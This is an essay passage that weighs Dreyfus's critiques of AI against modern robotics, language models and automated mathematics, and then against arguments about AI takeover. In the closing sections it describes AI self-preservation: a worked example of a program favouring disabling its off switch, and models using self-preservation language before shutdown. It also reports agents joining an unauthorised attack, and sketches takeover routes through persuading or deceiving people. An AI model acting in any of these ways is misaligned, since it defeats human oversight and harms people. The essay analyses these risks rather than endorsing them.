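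| Physical Intelligence, December 2025 | Chores such as making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan | 52% success on average |
| Sony's table-tennis robot, 2026 | Matches against elite and professional players | Won 3 of 5 against elite players, lost both against professionals |

Robots have improved fastest at whole-body movement. At a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025, only 6 of 21 humanoid robots finished, and the winner took two hours and 40 minutes. A year later the winning robot ran the distance in about 50 minutes, faster than the human world record.

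Handling objects is harder for robots, and doing household chores is harder still. If failures are independent, a robot that succeeds at each chore 52 per cent of the time will complete five in a row only about 4 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time will do so only 59 per cent of the time. Practice on one job helps a great deal. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that a robot had made espresso drinks for most of a day after learning from its own attempts as well as from demonstrations. But the robot had trained for that job, so the result doesn't show that it could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, where a person who knows how to make coffee can usually find the cups.

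Physical Intelligence also tested its chores on a network that had learned from text and pictures but not from the company's large store of robot recordings. This network received the same demonstrations of each chore but completed none of them. Training on text and pictures evidently does little to teach a machine physical tasks such as washing a frying pan, as Dreyfus would have expected.

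## Machines that learn

The programs that did what Hubert Dreyfus had doubted machines could do in go, speech and conversation all contain neural networks. He and his brother Stuart wrote about neural networks when the networks could still do very little. They thought networks escaped their main objection to symbolic AI but would probably face a different one.

### The perceptron and its critics

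*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) describes early AI as a contest between two research programmes, one to represent the world in symbols and the other to imitate the way a brain learns. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, led the second. He expected intelligent behaviour to be very hard to write down, so he wanted a device that could learn it from examples. His perceptron multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and output "yes" if the total was high enough. Training changed the weights after a mistake.

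In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a mathematical study of perceptrons. They proved, for example, that a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable weights needs an impractically large number of units to tell whether a picture contains an odd or even number of dots. The Dreyfus brothers accepted the proofs but pointed out that they did not cover networks with more layers. For those, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment" that the approach was sterile. Most researchers dropped networks anyway. The brothers argued that symbolic AI and network research had both solved easy problems, and that neither had shown it could go further. In their view, researchers preferred symbolic AI because they shared an old philosophical belief that every orderly activity has a theory behind it.

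Neural networks became popular again in the mid-1980s, which helped the Dreyfus brothers answer critics who had kept asking what could produce intelligent behaviour if not rules. In *Mind over Machine*, the brothers had suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, an idea that Dreyfus later called "vague and implausible". A trained network was a much better answer, because it responded to new cases without storing either rules or a list of old cases.

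### How a network assigns blame

A network with several layers is hard to train because an error at the output could come from any weight in any layer. The usual solution is backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error.

Take a network with one input, two weights in a row and one output. It multiplies the input by the first weight, then the result by the second. With an input of 1 and weights of 2 and 3, the output is 6. Suppose the right answer is 5.

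- The second weight multiplies a 2, so a small change in it changes the output by 2 times as much.
- The first weight's effect passes through the second weight, so a small change in it changes the output by 3 times as much.
- Training lowers each weight in proportion to its effect. If it lowers the second by 0.1 and the first by 0.15, they become 2.9 and 1.85.
- The new output is 2.9 × 1.85 = 5.365, so nearly two-thirds of the error has gone.

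In a larger network, the calculation starts at the output and goes back one layer at a time, using each layer's result to work out the result for the layer before it. One backward pass gives the effect of every weight. Without this method, a programmer would have to change each weight slightly in turn and run the whole network again each time to measure its effect.

Stuart Dreyfus helped to work out this calculation for problems such as planning a flight path. A flight path consists of many small steering decisions, any of which may cause an error at the end. Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961 showed how to trace that error back through the earlier decisions. In 1962 Stuart published a simpler derivation that used only the chain rule, the rule in calculus for multiplying the effects of successive steps. Other researchers later applied the method to neural networks, and a 1986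 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular. Stuart wrote about the connection in 1990.

### Skill without a theory

The brothers most liked that networks could learn a task without anyone supplying a theory of it. Dreyfus gives the example of NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud. Its trainers gave it strings of seven characters with the correct pronunciation of the middle one, but no pronunciation rules. At first its output sounded like noise, but after many hours of training, a native speaker could easily understand it.

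The network might have discovered such rules for itself. To test this, Dreyfus proposed training several networks on the same task from different starting weights and seeing whether they all came to detect the same features. In NETtalk's case, researchers had looked for consistent features and found none. Dreyfus had also argued in 1988, with Stuart, that a network's features cannot amount to a theory, because every correction changes them. He withdrew this argument in a note to the 1992 introduction, since a network that had found the right theory would need no more corrections.

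Later evidence is less favourable to Dreyfus. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT compared many networks and found that the more capable ones were more alike in which things they represented as similar, even when one had learned from pictures and another from text. This suggests that networks learn some structure that belongs to the subject and not just to their own training, though it falls short of a written theory.

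### What counts as the same kind of thing

The brothers' main doubt about networks concerned generalisation, which means responding correctly to cases that were not in the training examples. Suppose a trainer wants a network to say "yes" to one kind of object. The network receives two facts about each object: whether it is red or green, and whether it is a ball or a box. The trainer shows it a red ball (yes) and a green box (no). Four rules fit these examples perfectly:

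| Rule | Red ball | Green box | Green ball | Red box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say yes to balls | yes | no | yes | no |
| Say yes to red things | yes | no | no | yes |
| Say yes only to red balls | yes | no | no | no |
| Say yes to anything red or ball-shaped | yes | no | yes | yes |

The four rules cover every possible combination of answers for the two objects the network has not seen, so the examples alone cannot determine the answer for either one. More examples help, but the number of possible objects grows faster. With 20 facts of this kind there are about a million possible objects, and a thousand examples leave the answers for nearly all of them undetermined. A network therefore needs some tendency to prefer certain rules to others.

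Dreyfus and Dreyfus asked what should count as successful learning in a network. If a network outputs "yes" for a red box, it may have failed to learn about balls, or it may have learned about red things instead. They compared this to intelligence tests that ask for the next number in a sequence. After 2, 4, 8, the next number can be 16 if the numbers double, or 14 if the gaps between them grow by two. People mostly agree on which answer is natural, but a network may not produce the same one.

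Designers can build a network so that it can only learn rules they consider reasonable. The brothers argued that such a network has the designer's intelligence for that one setting, but no common sense to use elsewhere. The alternative was a network that generalises as people do because it resembles them. They thought it might need the brain's size, structure and initial connections. To learn from its own experience rather than from a trainer, it would also have to share human needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body that could get hurt. They concluded that research on networks might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail".

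### The tanks in the forest

Dreyfus illustrated the difficulty with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a network to tell photographs of a forest with tanks from photographs without them. It did well on unseen photographs from the same batch but failed on a new batch. Someone then noticed that in the first batch, the photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise shadows instead of tanks.

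The story has become famous, but Dreyfus gave no source for it and it may never have happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions that disagree about the details, and found none in print before 1992. Researchers did study tank recognition in the 1960s. At a conference, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked whether the network in some of this work could be responding to the weather, and nobody seems to have published an answer. Branwen thinks the legend probably grew out of this question.

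This mistake is fairly common. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. The networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common among patients at one hospital, so the source of an X-ray was a useful clue to the diagnosis, and the networks did worse on X-rays from elsewhere. This is better evidence than the tank story for the Dreyfus brothers' point that a network can classify its examples correctly for the wrong reason.

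### Learning from rewards

The brothers also objected that in supervised learning, where a trainer gives the right answer for each example, the trainer provides most of the intelligence. When circumstances change, the trainer may not know the right answers either, as happened to many forecasters in the oil crisis of 1973. They preferred reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards or penalties that follow.

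Their example is a device that learns the shortest route across a city without a map. For each intersection, it stores only its best estimate of the distance to the destination. Suppose its estimate for one intersection is 5 kilometres. It turns left there, travels 2 kilometres and reaches another intersection with an estimate of 2 kilometres. The estimated total is now 4 kilometres, so the device lowers its estimate for the first intersection and becomes more likely to turn left there next time. After many trips, the estimates become accurate. A backgammon program had used this idea to reach the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself.

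The brothers thought this fitted human skill well, since people also learn mostly by trial and error and can tell how good a situation is without being able to explain why. But they saw no way for such a program to work out what is relevant. They imagined a baseball manager who consults a computer and then sends in a substitute batter. The substitute has a lower batting average and a worse record against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher is left-handed. But he has a better record in day games, and this is a day game. The computer can supply any number of such facts, but the manager has to see which of them matter today.

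A program could keep statistics on which facts had mattered in the past. Dreyfus gave three reasons why this would not be enough:

1. A fact may matter only in combination with others, and there are far too many combinations to keep statistics on.
2. A fact may matter in one situation and not in another, so the program would need separate statistics for each situation.
3. The program has to start from a fixed list of facts and cannot add new ones.

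Dreyfus thought the brain coped partly because it had hundreds of trillions of adjustable connections, far more than any foreseeable computer could have. He also thought that a person's recent experience affects what seems relevant now, and that programming this would take a breakthrough. He judged substantial progress towards "this kind of brain-inspired AI" highly unlikely in the foreseeable future.

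### How a language model is trained

A language model gets its examples from ordinary text. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe the process as a chain that turns human writing into tokens, tokens into datasets, and datasets into a set of weights. In more detail, it goes like this:

1. A program cuts a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number.
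2. The network starts with random weights.
3. It receives a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every token that could come next.
4. The training program looks up the token that really came next and calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it. If the text runs "the waitress brought the menu" and the network gave "menu" a probability of 1 per cent, the penalty is 4.6. At 20 per cent it would be 1.6.
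5. Backpropagation works out how each weight affected the penalty, and the program adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it.
6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 over trillions of tokens.
7. Trainers then show the network examples of good answers to questions and instructions.
8. In a last stage, the network learns from rewards. For mathematics and programming, another program can often check the answer. For other questions, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which one they would prefer. Its predictions serve as the reward.

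Steps 3 to 6 avoid a choice the Dreyfus brothers thought unavoidable, between having a trainer specify the right answers and having the network learn from its own life, for which it would need something like a human body. When a network learns from text, nobody has to specify the answers, because the next word is already there. People wrote the text for their own reasons, and in doing so recorded many human judgments about what goes with what. It is partly true that people still supply the intelligence. But the brothers' complaint about trained networks was that a designer chose in advance which situations the intelligence would apply to, and here no designer did.

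Step 8 is relevant to Dreyfus's other objection, that nobody can write a rule for how satisfying each result is in everyday life. Trainers let a network learn the rule from people's choices instead of writing it themselves. The learned rule is imperfect but good enough to be useful.

### How attention weighs the context

Most language models use a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Its central calculation, called attention, lets each token take information from the tokens around it.

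For every token, the network holds a long list of numbers that represents what the token means so far. It multiplies this list by three sets of learned weights to get three new lists: a query, a key and a value. The query represents what the token needs from others, the key what it offers, and the value the information it will pass on. The whole calculation is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each query. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for how well they match. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large, and the softmax function turns them into shares that add up to 1.

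Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen makes a good example. Suppose the network has read about a child looking for a toy box and reaches the word "pen". Among the earlier words, "child" and "toy" might each score 2, "box" 1 and "the" 0. The softmax function raises the number e (about 2.718) to each score and divides by the total:

| Earlier word | Score | e raised to the score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
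| child | 2 | 7.39 | 40% |
| toy | 2 | 7.39 | 40% |
| box | 1 | 2.72 | 15% |
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 5% |

The network mixes the values of these words in these proportions and adds the result to its representation of "pen", which moves towards the meaning "playpen". In a spy story, the earlier words would be different and the same weights would move "pen" towards the writing tool. (The scores here are invented, and a real network calculates many such sets of shares at once, then repeats the process through dozens of layers.)

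This deals with all three of Dreyfus's difficulties, at least for text, though he was right that doing so would take a breakthrough. Each layer works on the results of the one before, so the network can respond to combinations without keeping statistics on every one. It calculates the shares afresh for each text, so a word can matter in one story and not in another. It has no fixed list of relevant facts, because training determines what the numbers stand for and any text can enter as tokens. The earlier part of the text also affects how the network processes the next word, much as Dreyfus said recent experience should.

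The regress of rules that need further rules stops here too. Every step follows an exact rule for multiplying and adding, but none of these rules mentions pens or toys. Heman Shakeri, a data scientist who criticises deep learning from Heidegger's point of view, accepts in *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) that attention can pick out relevant features without the regress that Dreyfus described.

### Common sense, translation and varied patterns

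In 1972, Dreyfus listed the kind of program that could handle non-formal activities as "None." One of his examples of these activities was translation that depends on context, which requires the common sense that Lenat tried to write down for Cyc.

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." A program has to say what is too big. Changing the last word to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so the grammar is no help. Levesque named the test after Winograd, who had first used such a pair of sentences. By 2019 several language models with extra training on similar sentences scored above 90 per cent. Vid Kocijan and colleagues, in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), accepted that programs had beaten the test but did not think this proved the programs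 had common sense.

Machine translation has gone from useful to very good. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, professional annotators marked the errors that 60 systems made on documents several paragraphs long. Google's general-purpose language model Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best for most language pairs. The organisers had picked difficult texts because the older ones no longer showed much difference between the best systems. Translations were worse for languages with little training text.

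Dreyfus also wrote "None" for varied and distorted patterns. In November 2025 the Canadian historian Mark Humphries tested Google's Gemini 3 on English letters and records in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century handwriting, and it got fewer than 2 per cent of the characters wrong. In 2024 Andreas Plesner and colleagues at ETH Zurich tried a fairly ordinary image network on some of the Google picture puzzles that websites use to keep machines out, and it solved every one.

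But machines can still report what they expect instead of what a picture shows. In 2025 An Vo and colleagues showed leading models altered pictures of familiar things, such as an animal with an extra leg or a three-striped sports logo with a fourth stripe, and asked them to count the legs or stripes. The models had learned the normal number and usually gave it, so they were right only about 17 per cent of the time. Dreyfus had written in 1992 that a network needs humanlike expectations to notice when something does not fit them, but these models had the expectations and still often failed to notice.

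### Theorems with no mechanical procedure

Dreyfus had classed theorem proving with chess and expected programs to have limited success at it. In 1996 EQP, a symbolic program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved a conjecture in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. If this result counts as important, Simon's forecast of an important new theorem came true 29 years late.

In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. That score is enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English.

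In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Seven points, for example, can have 12 such pairs if six of them form a regular hexagon around the seventh. Erdős conjectured that, as the number of points n grows, the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than n, eventually staying below n raised to any fixed power above 1. According to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

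The Riemann hypothesis was a much more famous problem. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it puts a tight limit on how irregular the prime numbers can be. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are below a number x. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x above 2,657 the estimate is wrong by less than

√x · ln x / (8π)

For x = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true number is 78,498. The error is about 130, well within the limit of 550. Computers had checked enormous numbers of cases, but they can never check them all.

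On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's language model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge had Claude start with an easier version of the problem, then steered the work towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end of the argument. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before. Yates pointed out that day in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) that people still had to check that the statement in the code was really the Riemann hypothesis. The next day two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical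 library endorsed the proof, expressing "full confidence" in it in an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

Dreyfus had recommended that people and machines divide such work, and Alpöge and Claude did. But in 1972 the mathematician had the ideas and the machine worked out formulas. Here the machine also contributed an idea, a role Dreyfus had reserved for people. Symbolic AI also contributed to the result. Lean follows only explicit rules, and without it nobody could have checked 17 million lines in a day.

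### Research as an open-ended problem

Dreyfus's last "None" was for open-ended problems, where part of the work is deciding what matters. Everyday research is a good example, unlike work on a famous conjecture, where the mathematician already knows exactly what to prove. Two measurements from November 2026 show how well language models do at everyday research.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported on tasks that its researchers had given to AI agents. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

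For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. Two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

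Models' trouble picking out important findings looks a lot like the relevance problem, which gives Dreyfus some support. But he had expected programs to make no progress on it, and a success rate that doubles in seven months does not suggest a barrier. A simpler explanation for Epoch's results is that models are trained on many finished reports and few records of how researchers decided what to leave out.

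### Heidegger's readers on deep learning

Several writers still criticise AI on grounds similar to Dreyfus's. Some of their claims are predictions that a program will fail at some task. Others are that a program understands nothing, however well it performs, and no test result could count against these.

Shakeri makes mostly the second kind of claim. He grants that the engineering works and says the question is now what a machine is doing when it performs a task. He answers that it calculates, and that it lacks what Heidegger called care, the concern people have for how their lives go, because it cannot die and has nothing at stake. His example is a model that gives one reading of a situation a probability of 60 per cent and another 40 per cent. The model can express uncertainty this way, but in his view it cannot recognise that some situations call for commitment instead of a probability.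 When engineers improve a method, for example by making its confidence more accurate, Shakeri replies that it is still calculation, which is true but would also be true of a machine that did everything people can do.

Shakeri also predicts some failures. He says that programs that generate pictures produce trousers with three legs because they have no grasp of what trousers are for, and that more data or larger networks cannot, even in principle, fix this. His evidence is a study by Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli, who explained such errors in small networks trained on small pictures, so it is weak evidence about the much larger programs in use now. He also holds that a program cannot question its own goal, and gives the example of a medical system that saved money by refusing care to expensive patients and had no way to consider whether saving money was the right aim. But a language model asked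 to review that system would probably object, because it has learned from people who object to such things. Shakeri could answer that the model does not care about the patients, but that reply concerns what the model is like inside rather than what it can do.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make riskier predictions in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*. They argue that a language model relates words only to other words, while people also have a sense of time, mood and the use of things, which rules out absurd continuations before they arise. They therefore predict that hallucinations, fluent statements with no basis, will cluster where such a sense is needed, and that larger models and better training can hide the problem but not solve it. They give seven examples from GPT-4. Told that the flashlight is in the drawer and the batteries are on the shelf, it said that the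 flashlight was on the shelf. In another example, a man without an umbrella reaches for sunscreen because heavy rain is forecast.

They deserve credit for proposing a theory that could be proven wrong, but their evidence for it is weak. They picked seven answers from a model that was already more than two years old and did not report how often it got such questions right. They also gave twelve models a made-up history of reasoning before a shutdown message, which led ten of them to use more language about self-preservation. Any theory on which models continue the text they receive would predict that.

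Their explanation has a more specific fault. They say that the design gives a model no option to hold back, since it must always produce another word. But the next words can be "I don't know". Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), argued that models guess because training and tests reward a lucky guess more than an honest admission. They compared two OpenAI models on factual questions:

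| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two models had about the same amount of knowledge, but one made almost three times as many errors. Training can therefore remove a large share of hallucinations without giving a model a sense of time or mood. Some hallucinations remain, so the prediction that some always will is unresolved.

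Floridi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They discuss the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols can mean something and not just refer to more symbols. In their view, language models avoid this problem without solving it, because they use text that already has meaning for the people who wrote it. They call an answer sound if it contains only statements that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and a hallucination otherwise. This definition handles new proofs poorly. If the ideal person can work out everything that follows from the sources, the disproof of Erdős's conjecture was sound, even though no real person had managed it in 80 years. If the ideal person can do only what experts can, the disproof was a hallucination that happened to be true. It is fair to say that a model's abilities come from meaning people have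 already put into text, but this sets no obvious limit on those abilities.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman has made a related argument since the 1980s, when she watched people struggle with a photocopier that had a built-in help program. The program could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button, so it misidentified what they were trying to do. In *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, Suchman (2026) cites Dreyfus's 1992 book and argues that the important differences between people and machines have persisted through every change of technique. She holds that when people talk, they work out together what they mean as circumstances change, and that this ability cannot be turned into digital input. This newer argument is about what conversation is, whereas the photocopier study identified failures that anyone could observe. Suchman says she does not want to belittle what computers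 can do, so a program that talks well does not count against her argument, but the argument then does not support the claim in her title.

### Vindication or refutation

Shakeri reports that many people who work in AI dismiss Dreyfus because their programs no longer use rules. Dreyfus's defenders cite the same fact as proof that he was right. Deep learning strongly vindicates his critique of symbolic AI. Decades of writing down common sense achieved far less than networks did by learning it from examples, and a trained network's skill lies in its connection strengths, as Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus said of the brain. The brothers also backed networks when most of the field had only recently stopped ignoring them.

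It is a much worse result for what they said about networks. They listed several things that a network might need before it could generalise as people do:

| What a network might need | What language models have |
|---|---|
| The brain's size | About a trillion weights in the largest open model of 2025, one per cent or less of the connections Dreyfus gave for the brain |
| The brain's structure and initial connections | A design chosen because it trains well, with random weights at the start |
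| A humanlike body that can get hurt | None |
| Human needs, desires and emotions | Rewards based on human preferences and checkable answers |
| Goals from an ongoing culture | A large part of what that culture has written |

Only the last condition comes close to being met. The brothers had said "perhaps" about the brain's size and structure, so they were not committed to those. They were firmer about the body and the needs, but they considered only networks that learned from their own experience, not ones that learned from people's. In 1992 Dreyfus concluded that building a device enough like people "to act and learn in our world" was at least as unlikely as writing down common sense. The slow progress of household robots still gives that conclusion some force for machines that have to act in the physical world, but a machine did not have to be much like people to handle language, mathematics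 and programming.

By the time of deep learning, the Dreyfus brothers had stopped claiming that digital computers could never do such things, so deep learning does not refute them on that point. Hubert had called for non-digital machines in 1965, but in 1992 he treated a network simulated on a digital computer as a real alternative to symbolic AI. He now objected that nobody knew how to make a computer learn what people learn, and he was right about that for roughly another twenty years.

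## From unreachable intelligence to no takeover

People who think human-level machines can't be built have an easy reason not to fear a machine takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. Hubert Dreyfus never made this argument explicitly, but he came close twice in his 1972 book and again forty years later.

### What Dreyfus wrote about control

In the introduction to the book, Dreyfus quotes an editorial that Minsky wrote in 1968. Minsky expected programmers to learn before long how to make machines work on improving their own problem-solving. Past a certain threshold, he wrote, this could start "a spiral of acceleration", and it might be hard to perfect a reliable "governor" (the device that limits an engine's speed) to restrain it. Two years later, *Life* magazine quoted several computer scientists who expected a machine with the general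 intelligence of an average person within three to fifteen years, and genius level a few months after that.

Dreyfus answered that it was high time to compare Simon's forecasts with what had happened. Fourteen years had passed since the forecasts, he wrote, and now "we are being warned that it may soon be difficult to control our robots". He also complained that philosophers and theologians were debating what thinking machines would mean for humanity before anyone had checked whether machines could read simple sentences.

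This was a fair answer to the scientists in *Life*, who had given dates. It works less well against Minsky, who had said what might happen once machines passed a threshold. Simon's missed deadlines are evidence about how soon machines will reach it, but not about whether people could control them afterwards.

The second passage comes at the end of the chapter on human needs. Dreyfus had just argued that machines cannot be like human beings. He now worried that people who came to think of themselves as digital devices might start to live like them, with fixed values and with rules in place of skills. "Our risk is not the advent of super-intelligent computers," he concluded, "but of subintelligent human beings." He thought this change in how people understand themselves had been under way for two thousand years. It could happen whether computers turned out well or badly, so the two risks he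 contrasted could both be real.

In a 2012 paper on first-step fallacies, Dreyfus discussed the singularity, the moment when machines that design better machines leave human intelligence far behind. He repeated his point about early successes, and saw no reason to think that AI was progressing towards its goal, or even that the goal was possible. He criticised the hope for a singularity as much as the forecast. He thought that people who looked forward to it wanted to escape death by turning themselves into information, and he advised them to accept, and perhaps enjoy, having bodies that die.

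At about the same time, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited him to answer a survey on when machines would be able to do most human jobs. He refused, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) quotes his reply with his permission. He called any discussion of "imminent super-intelligence" misguided, said it showed no understanding of the failure of all work in AI, and described the questionnaire as a waste of time.

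### The inference step by step

Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A takeover requires machines with at least human-level intelligence.
2. Nobody can build such machines.
3. So there will be no takeover.
4. So nobody needs to prepare for one.

Step 3 follows from the first two. Step 4 needs more support, because people who are only fairly sure of steps 1 and 2 may still have reason to prepare.

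Dreyfus did not argue for step 1, and his book does not support step 2 as stated, because his objection in principle applied only to minds built from explicit facts and rules. He left open the possibility of an artificial agent with a body. This makes his argument less reassuring, since a machine with a body and needs like ours would have more motive to compete with people than a chess program would.

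### Competence without understanding

The usual argument for a singularity comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965, the year of Dreyfus's RAND paper. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

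In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restates the argument in a way that bears on step 1. He points out that it needs one ability that can be used to produce more of itself, rather than a single quantity called intelligence. Programming is an example, since a program that is good at programming can write a better one. The argument also needs other abilities to improve along with that one. The abilities he lists as worth caring about include doing science, creating weapons and taking over the world. He leaves open which of them would improve together, so a system might become dangerous in a few respects and stay far below human level in others.

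Chalmers also judges machines by what they do. If their outputs look superintelligent, he argues, they will transform the world "whether or not these systems are truly conscious or intelligent". A takeover would presumably require planning, persuasion and skill with computers, and language models already have some of each. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or the language model GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive, and it did not need to care about the topic or the opponent to do so.

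Dreyfus's work does give step 1 some support when it comes to physical tasks. Lasting control over human affairs would require keeping power stations and chip factories running, and robots still handle objects badly. But a system that could pay, persuade or deceive people could get them to do the physical work. Without good robots, a takeover would be slower and easier to reverse. That is a reason to think a takeover less likely, but it doesn't mean that one would require human-level intelligence of every kind.

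### From "not by rules" to "not at all"

Chalmers answers Dreyfus by name on step 2. He attributes to Dreyfus the view that no computational machine could ever emulate human thought. This is stronger than what Dreyfus held, but the answer also works against the weaker view. Good's argument does not require an AI to follow symbolic rules, or even to be a computer. If the brain is a physical system that works in some other way, people can try to build a system that works the same way.

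In a later paper, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his article. Some commentators thought AI would lack a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that engineers could supply both, by giving the AI a robot body among other intelligent systems or by simulating its surroundings along with its brain. He allowed a century for simulating brain cells and their connections, another for the rest of the brain's structure and a third for the body and its environment. He admitted these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates". Dreyfus had dismissed such models as unrealistic, but he was judging how hard they would be to build, and three centuries of work might overcome that difficulty.

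Müller and Bostrom's survey suggests that expectations of human-level machine intelligence depended little on explicit rules by then. They asked which approaches would contribute most to machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person, and respondents could choose several. Systems based on logic were chosen by 21 per cent, neural networks by 40 per cent, and methods not yet known by 33 per cent. Someone counting on neural networks or unknown methods could accept everything Dreyfus said about rules without changing their forecast. Eighteen per cent said that no method would ever work, which is what step 2 requires.

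### How small a chance is small enough

A critic may still think that step 2 is probably true. Replying to commentators who considered other dangers more important, Chalmers argues that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. He adds that thousands of people could go on studying the internet, and millions the environment, at the same time.

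A rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. Take a research programme that costs $1 billion, and let p be the chance that people build machines capable of a takeover. Suppose that such machines would then have a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that the programme would reduce this danger by a hundredth. The expected number of lives saved is

8 billion × p × 0.1 × 0.01 = 8 million × p

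If p is 1 per cent, that comes to 80,000 lives. Whether this is enough depends on what else the money could do:

| What $1 billion should achieve | Lives it must save | Smallest p that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| As much as a typical US safety regulation, at about $10 million a life | 100 | 1 in 80,000 |
| As much as a very effective health charity, at about $5,000 a life | 200,000 | 1 in 40 |

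The figures for the danger and for the programme's effect are invented, and counting future generations would lower both thresholds. But on these numbers, a confident sceptic could reasonably prefer to buy malaria nets. To call preparation pointless, the sceptic would have to put p below 1 in 80,000. Dreyfus's arguments cannot support that much confidence. He said himself that he had no proof, and some of his firmest expectations, such as those about chess and dictation, turned out wrong.

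This kind of reasoning is easy to abuse, since anyone can invent a catastrophe and give it a tiny probability. But informed people had given this one a much higher probability. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave, on average, an 18 per cent chance that machines able to do most jobs would lead to an existential catastrophe, and even the most-cited AI researchers among them gave 8 per cent.

### Goals without needs

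Another argument against a takeover is that a machine without human needs would not want anything, and so would have no reason to seize control. Dreyfus did not draw this conclusion, but his chapter on needs quotes a relevant passage by Satosi Watanabe, who worked on pattern recognition. Watanabe wrote that people derive their objectives from their values, while a machine has only objectives. An objective would therefore be "the final arbiter" of what a robot does, but not of what a person does. Once someone has set the objective, Watanabe wrote, "the machine can pursue it just as the man can".

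Dreyfus thought Watanabe had noticed something important but explained it badly, because talk of values already treats human concerns as a kind of list. Neither was writing about danger, but people who fear a takeover have in mind just this kind of machine, one whose objective settles every decision. A manager told to cut costs will normally stop short of poisoning the staff, because he cares about other things too. If Dreyfus was right that nobody can write those other concerns down, a machine that follows a written objective will lack some of them.

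Bostrom developed this worry in a 2012 paper printed directly before Dreyfus's in the same issue of *Minds and Machines*. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Suppose a program earns one point for each day it keeps a factory running, up to 100 days, and each day there is a 1 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off permanently. Its expected score is about 63 points, or 100 if it disables the switch. A search for the plan with the most points will therefore favour disabling the switch unless something else in the program's objective counts against that, even though the program has no fear of death or wish for power.

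Real systems are not built around one simple score like this, and it is an open question how far training gives them stable goals of any kind. But they can act against people's wishes without human motives. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the evaluator METR reported that AI agents had joined an unauthorised attack on another company's systems.

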